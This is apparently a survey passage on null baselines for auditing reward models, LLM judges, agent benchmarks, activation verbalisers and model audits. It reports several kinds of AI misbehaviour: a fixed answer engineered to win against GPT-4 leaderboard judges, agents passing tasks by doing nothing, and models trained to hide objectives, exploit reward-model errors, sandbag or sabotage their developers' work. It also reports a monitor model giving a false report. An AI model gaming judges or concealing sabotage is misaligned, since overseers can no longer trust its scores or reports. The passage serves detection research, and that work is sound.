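To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt *x* and ask which is better. Each comparison yields a *preference pair*, a preferred answer *y*<sub>+</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>−</sub>. The reward model gives every answer a number *r*(*x*, *y*), and the most common method converts the difference between two numbers into a probability:

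P(*y*<sub>+</sub> beats *y*<sub>−</sub>) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>+</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>−</sub>)])).

A score difference of 2 gives an 88% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives the full objective. Developers usually start from a finished language model because scoring an answer requires some understanding of the prompt and the answer, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes. They then use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several answers.

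A judge needs no preference pairs. Its instructions contain the prompt, one or two answers and the grading criteria, and it returns a score or picks a winner. The instructions may also list things to ignore. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, includes a grading prompt with instructions to ignore tone, formatting, language, length and the order of the answers. A judge may not follow such instructions.

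An audit of a reward model or AI judge checks whether its scores depend on how well an answer serves the prompt. A reward model is the evaluator when it scores a chatbot, but in an audit it is the target model, and the evaluator is the set of preference pairs used to test it. If the preferred answers in that set can be recognised without their prompts, a reward model can do well in the audit without judging how well any answer serves its prompt.

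### Withholding the prompt

A well-known example of this problem comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is performing" follows, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" could be true or false. To build large datasets, researchers showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind.

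In 2018, groups led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, the best-known dataset, the classifiers were right 67% and 69% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The workers had left clues in their wording. Contradictions often contained words such as "nobody", and hypotheses that followed from the premise often used vague words such as "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues also found that models given both sentences did much worse on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on several but not all, so the flaw lay in how people had built particular datasets.

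A score obtained with part of the input missing is called a *partial-input baseline*. With preference pairs, withholding the answers would be pointless, because a reward model that sees only the prompt has to give both answers the same score. Withholding the prompt is more informative:

1. Remove the prompt from every training and test pair.
2. Train a new reward model of the same design on the answers alone.
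3. Measure how often it ranks the preferred answer first in held-out pairs.
4. Repeat the procedure with each prompt swapped for one from another pair, so that the input keeps its usual form.

The result shows how much can be predicted from the answers alone. A version that takes less compute withholds the prompt from a reward model that is already trained. This tests whether that particular model relies on the prompt, but the model may also behave oddly because its training included no inputs without prompts.

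Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran the less demanding version on four reward models for mathematics. Developers had trained these models to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, without using preference pairs. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model chose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four sets of problems.

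| Reward model | One solution, no choice | Choice with the question | Choice without it | Choice with another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

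(The paper prints 64.7 for the larger Qwen model with the wrong question, but the four scores average 64.5.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent with itself more than whether it solves the problem. The Qwen results are weak evidence for this. The smaller model gained only 2.1 points from choosing with the question, and removing the question reduced that gain by only 0.4 points. On one set of 500 problems, that model did slightly better without the question at every number of solutions tried, so differences of this size are probably noise. The Llama models gained much more with the question, 10.4 and 8.2 points, and kept 7.4 and 6.3 of those points without it, or roughly three-quarters.

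This result is weaker evidence against the reward model than it looks, because a written solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and many mistakes are arithmetic slips. A careful teacher could also reject many wrong solutions without seeing the question. Withholding the question therefore removes less information than withholding a premise does. An auditor could test whether a reward model would accept a flawless solution to the wrong problem by adding such solutions to the candidates.

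Even a perfect reward model would do poorly in the last column, where each question is swapped for another problem's. It would give every candidate a low score, because none of them answers the question, and would then choose roughly at random. Its accuracy would fall to that of a single solution. Both Llama models fell to roughly this level, so they must use the question when they have it. Unlike removing the question, swapping it adds a conflict as well as taking information away.

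Both answers in a preference pair usually address the prompt. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred and rejected answers were about equally similar to their prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trained a "prompt decoder" on prompts and their responses, and its accuracy at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers was near 50%. A reward model could therefore detect a swapped prompt from the change of topic alone and still be useless at ranking two on-topic answers. Swapping the prompt is a harder test when the new prompt is close to the old one, such as the same request with a different word limit.

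### Flipping preferences but keeping length and style

In a label shuffle for preference pairs, researchers randomly choose which answer in each pair to label as preferred, retrain the reward model, and test it on real held-out pairs. Its accuracy will be close to 50%. But random labels also remove any preference for longer answers from the training data, so the result cannot show whether the reward model trained on the real labels learned anything beyond length.

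A more useful null would keep the influence of length and style and remove everything else. The design below extends the shuffles described earlier, and its numbers are worked examples, not experimental results.

1. For each pair, measure how the two answers differ in length, formatting, politeness and any other surface feature of interest.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference from these differences alone. It gives each pair a probability *p*.
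3. Redraw each preference at random, using that pair's *p*.
4. Train a reward model on the redrawn preferences and test it on real held-out pairs.
5. Repeat with new draws to get a null distribution.

Logistic regression suits this purpose because, when it is fitted without a penalty on large weights, the redrawn preferences have, on average, exactly the same gap in every measured feature as the real ones. If preferred answers were 12 words longer than rejected ones, they will still be 12 words longer on average, but only the measured features will affect which answer wins.

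Suppose that half of the pairs differ a lot in length and the longer answer wins 70% of them, while the other half differ little and the longer answer wins 52%. A reward model trained on the redrawn preferences can learn only to favour length, which is right 61% of the time. A real reward model with 63% accuracy is then only two percentage points better than favouring length, though it looks well above chance. The baseline would be lower on some data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* examined preferences in which the preferred answers were slightly longer on average, but length could not effectively separate them from the rejected ones. Sentiment and politeness also had little influence on their own. Features with little individual influence can still have a larger combined effect, so the regression should include them all at once.

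Many datasets come from rankings instead of single comparisons. For these, the null should redraw the whole ranking rather than toss a coin for each pair. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and six separate coin tosses have 64 possible outcomes, of which only 24 match a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking can produce.

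Comparison with even a well-made null of this kind is biased against the reward model. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, but the comparison counts their whole advantage as an effect of length. A reward model that scores only slightly better than the null may still be responding to completeness.

### One fixed answer on automatic leaderboards

The other simple way to test a scorer is to give it an answer that cannot be good. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction, to three leaderboards that use a GPT-4 model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each entrant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the entrant's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A null model should score close to zero with a competent judge, compared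 with 50% if the judge guessed.

Zheng and colleagues tried several fixed answers that simply asserted their own quality, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. But a fixed response they engineered to mislead the judge won 76.9%, or 86.5% after the leaderboard's correction for length. The best verified score of a real model at the time was 57.5%. The same approach reached a win rate of 83.0% on a second leaderboard, Arena-Hard-Auto, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on a third, MT-Bench. They designed it without access to the leaderboards' instructions.

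The 86.5% came from a deliberate search for the judge's weak points, so it is not a baseline for judging honest entrants. The plain fixed answers show what an entrant scores for saying nothing useful. The experiment showed that cheating was possible, not that anyone on the leaderboard had cheated. The result is more worrying for developers who train a model on a judge's scores, because training is also a search for whatever scores well.

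The length correction is meant to stop wordy answers from winning. Because the fixed response was short, the correction raised its score by almost ten points, even though the response had no content.

An auditor can run the same test on a reward model, but should compare the fixed answer with a real answer to the same prompt and report how often the fixed one wins. Raw scores on different prompts are not comparable, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every probability in the training formula unchanged. Both an empty string and a polite refusal are worth trying as the fixed answer. Refusals should win on some harmful requests, so a single average over all prompts would be hard to interpret.

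### Agents that do nothing

For AI agents, the equivalent of a fixed answer is taking no action. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct.

Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, pointed out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that does nothing. In WebArena, a test of agents on websites, some tasks have no answer, and the judge accepted an empty reply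 as correct.

Recognising an impossible request is a real skill, so these tasks are useful. But an agent can pass them either by applying the rules or because it couldn't use the tools. Out of 100 airline tasks, 38 are impossible and 62 are possible. An agent that passes 35 might have passed only impossible tasks or only possible ones. Evaluators could distinguish these agents by reporting the two groups separately, or by requiring the agent to explain to the customer why it refused.

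Real agents sometimes benefit from the same flaw by accident. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter. It opened the file, stopped without writing anything, and received full credit.

Zhu and colleagues responded with a checklist for building such tests. Its items include making correct final states complicated enough that trivial changes cannot produce them, and reporting results with suitable baselines. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven scored outcomes.

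Several groups have since run null agents on their own tests. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) evaluate an agent that converts databases from one system to another. They find that installing the converted code without errors proves little, because an empty conversion contains nothing that could fail and would also pass. When they compare 216 converted units with the original database, they can show that 108 are correct. They check how a null agent scores on a measure before they optimise any system against it.

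*CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, uses a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. After an early run showed that random responses passed some measures too easily, the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped another. In 100 later sessions, the script's pass rate was below 50% on every measure. It still scored 0.184 on the part of the benchmark that looks for expected effects in behaviour, because a few statistical tests come out significant by chance. A random agent can score quite differently from an idle one, because the random script always finishes the experiment and collects any credit for completion that an idle agent would miss.

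*CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, recommends running a trivial agent before publication and removing any family of tasks that agent solves. This could also remove tasks that test restraint, so 278 of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to prepare a payment or a similar step without carrying it out. An agent fails these tasks if it prepares nothing or if it carries out the step.

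Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used two nulls to find two faults in a benchmark where the task is to collect trade records from an unreliable source and remove duplicates. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, because the scorer checked the format and the report but never the records. The second null, a script with no language model, scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for two leading models, because the program around the model handled the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests.

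With a better scorer but the same surrounding program, all the models still tied. When Zhang and colleagues had the models do the work instead of the surrounding program, and also compared the records with the truth, scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 to 0. A benchmark for agents therefore needs both an empty submission to test the scorer and a script without a model to test the surrounding program.

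### Safety scores for unreadable answers

A judge can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool it. One judge that Grynets and colleagues used changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it was given them again, even with random sampling turned off. Repeating the same input is a quick check for inconsistency, but it doesn't show whether a judge is consistently influenced by something other than the property it is supposed to score.

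In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) looked for such an influence in the safety scores of 26 small language models with 124 million to 4 billion weights. In the usual scheme, the judge scores each response 0 if it is harmful, 0.5 if it is ambiguous and 1 if it is safe, and the model's safety score is the average. When 16 of these models were tested on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a GPT-4o judge rated 55% of their responses ambiguous.

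A model that answers every request with the same gibberish would get 0.5 each time, for a safety score of 0.5. A fluent model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and complies with the rest would score 0.4 and rank as less safe. The gibberish model would score 1 if ambiguous responses counted as safe and 0 if they counted as harmful. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings under several such rules. On average, a model's rank on HarmBench varied by more than seven places out of 16. On a set of short, plainly unsafe requests, where only 6% of labels were ambiguous, it varied by less than one place.

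Ambiguous labels were more common for prompts whose responses were less fluent, less coherent and less relevant to the request. Models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also received more ambiguous labels. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the scores partly measure whether a model writes well enough for anyone to judge its responses.

The evidence is correlational, and some of the correlation follows from the definitions. HarmBench uses 0.5 for a response that neither complies nor clearly refuses, which describes most irrelevant text, so the judge may be labelling such text correctly. If so, the mistake is in averaging the labels. A direct test of the judge would gradually garble the wording of responses that people have already classed as harmful or safe, and measure when the judge's labels change.

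Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of responses that are not ambiguous. This would give the gibberish model 0, the same as a model that complies with every harmful request. They present the adjusted score as a diagnostic, not a measure of safety. They also recommend reporting the share of ambiguous labels separately, which avoids this problem.

### Shuffling a judge's scores within groups

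Agreement with people, which researchers often cite to defend a judge, can be misleading. A judge may match people on broad categories and still be unable to assess individual cases.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions could do, and collected judgments from 25 graduate students for 1,500 of those questions. The models' and students' rankings had a correlation of 0.71. But the questions came from many sources, including medical exams and trivia. If the models and students merely agreed that medical mistakes are worse than trivia mistakes, the correlation could be high without any agreement about which medical mistakes are worst.

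Lei and colleagues therefore divided the questions into 38 groups, by source and by whether the question had an answer. They shuffled the models' scores within each group and recalculated the correlation, repeating this 9,999 times. Because each group kept its own scores, the shuffling removed only the agreement about individual questions within a group. No shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71 (permutation test, *p* = 0.0001). The models and the students therefore agreed about individual questions within the groups as well as about the groups themselves.

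How much more depends on the shuffled correlations, which Lei and colleagues do not report in their account of the test. Suppose that a share *b* of the variation in both sets of scores lies between groups, and that the models and the students agree perfectly about the group averages. The overall correlation is then approximately

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *w*,

where *w* is the correlation within groups. Shuffling makes *w* about zero, so the average shuffled correlation is *b*. If *b* were 0.1, a total of 0.71 would mean a within-group correlation of 0.68, and the models would be good at ranking individual questions. If *b* were 0.6, the within-group correlation would be only 0.28.

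The *p*-value hardly helps to distinguish these cases. With 1,500 questions, chance alone moves the within-group correlation by about 0.03 in either direction, so a real within-group correlation only slightly above 0.1 would usually be enough for the observed correlation to exceed all 9,999 shuffled ones. The average shuffled correlation, which the test has already produced, would show which case holds.

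## Auditors that are language models: what they can say without looking

A probe contains nothing about lying until a team trains it on labelled examples, so the team can measure the probe's capacity by changing the labels. A language model used as a verbaliser or auditor already has knowledge of its own, including a good deal about AI models. It can say that a chatbot flatters its users without any access to the chatbot, and it will often be right because many chatbots do.

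To detect whether an auditor can guess the answers from the questions alone, the team has to withhold the target and leave the questions and answers unchanged. Shuffling the labels will not work, because it also breaks the link between questions and answers that the guesses rely on.

### Two ways to put activations into words

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this null on two verbalisation methods. They call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

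Patchscopes needs no training when the verbaliser is a copy of the target. The target processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the method copies the activation vector of the last token. The verbaliser then processes a different prompt, such as "The currency of this country is", with the copied vector inserted among its own activations. Researchers repeat this for each of the verbaliser's layers and count the result as correct if any output contains the right answer.

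Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbaliser on questions with known answers about activations. It inserts one layer of the target's activations, for every token, into the verbaliser, which produces a single answer.

### Answering from the text

Earlier researchers had tested both methods on six kinds of simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues repeated these tests, then gave the same language model the original text and the question without any activations. The table shows average accuracy.

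| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On Llama 3, LIT was significantly better than the text-only model on two kinds of fact and significantly worse on one. Its advantage may come partly from the format of its answers, because LIT trains the verbaliser to be brief and an answer counts only if it appears within the first 20 tokens.

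A verbaliser can therefore do well on this benchmark without the target. LIT may still have used the activations, but the benchmark can't show whether it did. The verbaliser and the target were copies of one model, so both contained the fact that Americans pay in dollars, and the right answer could have come from either.

Li and colleagues showed one way a verbaliser could succeed without learning anything privileged. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model. With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With a single activation, it averaged about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes, which gets one attempt per layer. Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 when limited to a single attempt from one fixed layer.

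Other researchers call this route, which Barez and colleagues also warned about, *text inversion*.

### Facts that only the target has learned

Li and colleagues invented fictional people to separate the two sources of knowledge. Their PersonaQA dataset gives each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbaliser, on biographies and interviews of these people. The dataset has three versions, and the table shows accuracy on Llama 3, averaged over the six attributes.

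| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| The same attributes, reassigned among people | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT got the country right for 72% of people in the first version, but only 3% after the reassignment. The verbaliser had evidently been guessing nationality from names. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving it activations from the target that had learned the reassigned attributes. Its answers matched the original attributes, which that target had never been taught, better than the reassigned ones. The remaining Patchscopes score came mostly from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and many attempts.

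The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because a verbaliser would have to produce a made-up word it had never encountered, and it might fail at that even if it could read the activations well. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second verbaliser on the invented facts before teaching it to read activations. These facts covered a larger set of people, and each attribute had at most ten possible values. They then paired this verbaliser with two targets.

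| Target | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned the invented facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Has never seen them | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Removing the knowledge from the target did not lower the score. Li and colleagues say a faithful verbaliser should score 0 on the second target. Guessing among ten values would score about 0.1, which is a fairer baseline, but most of these scores are well above that too.

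In such a test, the target should be given facts that the evaluator cannot know or guess, such as the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger used. Reassigning familiar attributes is usually better than inventing words, because an evaluator that finds the right answer can then express it.

Using several targets makes the test stricter. Train *K* copies of a model, each with a different secret, and give them all the same text. An evaluator that ignores the activations has the same probability *q*(*s*) of answering *s* whichever copy it examines. Its average accuracy is

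(1/*K*) × [*q*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *q*(*s*<sub>*K*</sub>)] ≤ 1/*K*,

because the probabilities of different answers cannot add up to more than 1. No amount of general knowledge can beat this limit.

### Newer verbalisers on the same kind of test

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied to an earlier version of this criticism with verbalisers trained on about a million varied examples. One of their tests used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, and the verbaliser named it 21% of the time. If all 20 models received the same prompts, an evaluator that ignored the activations could name the word at most 5% of the time on average.

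They also rebuilt the reassigned version of PersonaQA. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% for a trained one on open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the best possible score may be low too, because the activations may not hold the facts in a stable form. The fine-tuned targets answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy but were near chance on yes-or-no versions.

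*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides similar evidence for a newer kind of verbaliser, the natural language autoencoder. It compared descriptions of three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, at positions where all three had processed identical text. Each copy's own word appeared at 12% to 25% of those positions. Because the text was identical, rewriting it could not have produced three different words.

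Results on tasks closer to safety work are worse. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary number. They picked 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle the activations for each phrase from both kinds of puzzle. The oracle gave the same classification both times for 53 of the 54 phrases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, so a team that had tested only the incomplete puzzles could have wrongly concluded that it detected missing information about 59% of the time.

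Another test used questions about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle sometimes revealed more without the censored model's activations than with them. It was a fine-tuned copy of that model, so it contained the same facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently loosened the censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

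*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the poor results to scoring. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), accuracy was 0.50, but the AUROC, computed from the relative strength of "Yes" and "No", was 0.83. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had used AUROC for their own sycophancy test and got only 0.60. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle explained a model's changes of mind better with activations from the last 50 tokens than from only the last one (2.10 against 1.26 out of 5). With 50 tokens, it scored higher than a model that had the full text.

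### Reconstruction as a test of a description

In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation vector in words and a second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both models when the new vector is close to the original, so it needs no question-and-answer pairs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

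A description that allows good reconstruction can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

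Raw similarity can also flatter the method, because activations from one model tend to resemble each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations, calls this the floor, and rescales the score:

(similarity − floor) / (1 − floor).

With a floor of 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 counts as only 0.5.

There is some evidence that these descriptions do more than restate the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model judged hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone writing in English. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may have done some of the inferring itself.

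### Auditing a whole model with different kinds of access

An audit of a whole model has the same weakness on a larger scale. The best-known test is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal this, then had four teams of people investigate it without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

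This comparison of access covers only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would still be the one with the least access one time in four. Access to training data also differs from access to the model. The data included documents describing the reward-model errors, so a team could find the answer by searching them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated these kinds of access with an automated auditor. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it was unfamiliar with the original paper, which a better-informed auditor could have recalled. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor could find the root cause without any training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

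The auditor did better with the pretraining data alone than with all the training data. The incriminating documents were in the pretraining data, but when given everything, the auditor apparently assumed that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training and searched there first. An auditor's prior beliefs can therefore lower its score as well as raise it.

The autoencoder's success is harder to interpret in light of Li and colleagues' experiments, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbaliser from the misaligned model itself, so its weights already contained the planted documents. When the verbaliser described an activation as involving "known reward model biases", the phrase could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. This hardly matters for the game, since either source exposes what the model was taught. But a team would need to run the same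 verbaliser on activations from a clean model before claiming that the misaligned model was thinking about those biases at that moment.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, four models for each behaviour, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ended each run with ten predictions, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

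| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| A second model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. Tools that used activations helped on some models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group, but lowered it on the models trained most strongly against confession. This is consistent with the human game, where the successful teams also had training data. *AuditBench* notes that conversation alone was not enough in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game either, so the value of access seems to depend on what the target is hiding.

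It would be useful to add an agent that makes its ten predictions without any target. Several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and inventing citations, are common complaints about chatbots. If ten blind guesses covered three of the 14 behaviours, they would succeed 21% of the time, and the 35.5% success rate for ordinary conversation would be less impressive. Other behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, are hard to guess. The agent rarely found that one through conversation, but with a tool that made the target write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

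### False alarms on clean models

An auditor that always reports a hidden objective would win every game where the model has one. Measuring its false-alarm rate requires clean models, which have nothing hidden. Anthropic, for example, ran its sleeper-agent detector on a model without the backdoor. The game by Marks and colleagues doesn't provide a false-alarm rate because its only target had a planted objective. The success rates in *AuditBench* don't provide one either, because all 56 models have something to find. Its agent must also finish with ten predictions, so it would make ten accusations even against a clean model.

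Some tools produced false leads. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and also included two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of being a saboteur above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would get all five right only one time in ten.

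Two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would clear both a quarter of the time. The clean models also raised some concerns. One, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report.

The automated agent did much worse alone. Its summary and average scores distinguished only one of the three saboteurs from the benign models. Those averages would have exposed all three if Treutlein and colleagues had used the ordinary production model as their clean comparison, because every model in the game, benign or not, behaved worse than that one. A clean model therefore needs training similar to the suspect's. Otherwise the auditor may detect the side effects of fine-tuning instead of sabotage. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations that simple tools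 can read even on random text.

For comparison, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests a backdoor detector that is not a language model and reports 12 false alarms on 48 clean models, or 25%. At that rate, if one model in 100 had a backdoor and the detector caught every backdoor, about 25 of every 26 alarms would be false.

Researchers can also measure false alarms on clean inputs instead of clean models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. As a control, they ran it on 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as a rough noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. But with only 50 sessions, the true noise level could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that Claude recognised the test.

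### Descriptions that add nothing to the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness. They defend verbalisers mainly as a source of hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Because the evidence for this finding is in the training data, it would hold even if the verbaliser had only picked up a hint in the message that human readers had missed.

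They add that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian already supplies the guess. Li and colleagues also accept that verbalisers can provide insights, and object only to treating those insights, without controls, as facts about the target.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases people can learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning, a simpler method that weakens the case for using oracles because they are convenient. They expect oracles to be most valuable where a model does much of its computation without writing anything down, but then there is no written reasoning to check the oracle's description against.

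The defence also does not apply to reports that find nothing wrong. A lead can turn out to be useful when someone checks it, whatever its source. But if a verbaliser only restates the transcript, its failure to mention a hidden goal gives no more assurance than the transcript itself.

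## How to build a null for a particular evaluation

A team with a new evaluation can rarely reuse someone else's null unchanged. It has to work out what else could produce its score, and it should do so before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a comparison that the evaluator wins. The steps come in this order:

1. State the claim in a sentence that names the model, the property and the data it should hold for. "The probe is 92% accurate" only describes the probe. "The model's activations show whether it is deceiving a user, even in situations new to the probe" is a claim about the model.
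2. List what else could produce the score, such as luck, memorised scenarios, the wording of the responses or side effects of fine-tuning.
3. For each item on the list, choose a link to break, so that the rival explanation could still produce a high score but the claimed property could not.
4. Hold everything else fixed, including the balance of labels, the length and topic of the texts, the number of examples and the amount of tuning.
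5. Run the identical pipeline, from the raw data to the final score.
6. Add a positive control, preferably at several strengths.
7. Before looking at the real score, write down which comparison will decide the matter and how large a difference would be important.
8. Report every null, with its whole distribution as well as its average.

How to break a link depends on how the labels are arranged. Suppose the deceptive turns in an agent's long transcript come in runs. Shuffling the labels turn by turn would break up the runs and make the null too easy to beat. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, a study of brain recordings, avoided this problem by shifting each patient's whole sequence of labels by a random amount, which keeps the runs together but moves them to the wrong places.

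Small mismatches between the null and the real run can matter a great deal. In one of Braun's two simulations, estimating the baseline from half as many questions as the real comparison used raised the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 21.7%. Braun matches length by sorting the prompts into ten bands and sampling them so that both sets have the same distribution. Subtracting the effect of length statistically is riskier, because *Confound-leakage* shows that such corrections can carry information about the unwanted variable into the features. To test for this, researchers can shuffle the features, leave the labels and the unwanted variable unchanged, and apply the correction. Any score above chance must then come from the leak.

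A null pipeline that is identical to the real one repeats every selection step. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and chose the most informative brain regions again after each shuffle.

For its positive control, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and raised the harmful share from none to all, to see how strong a change had to be before a set of test questions detected it. The matching null compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference.

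### An invented example: 400 responses from 40 scenarios

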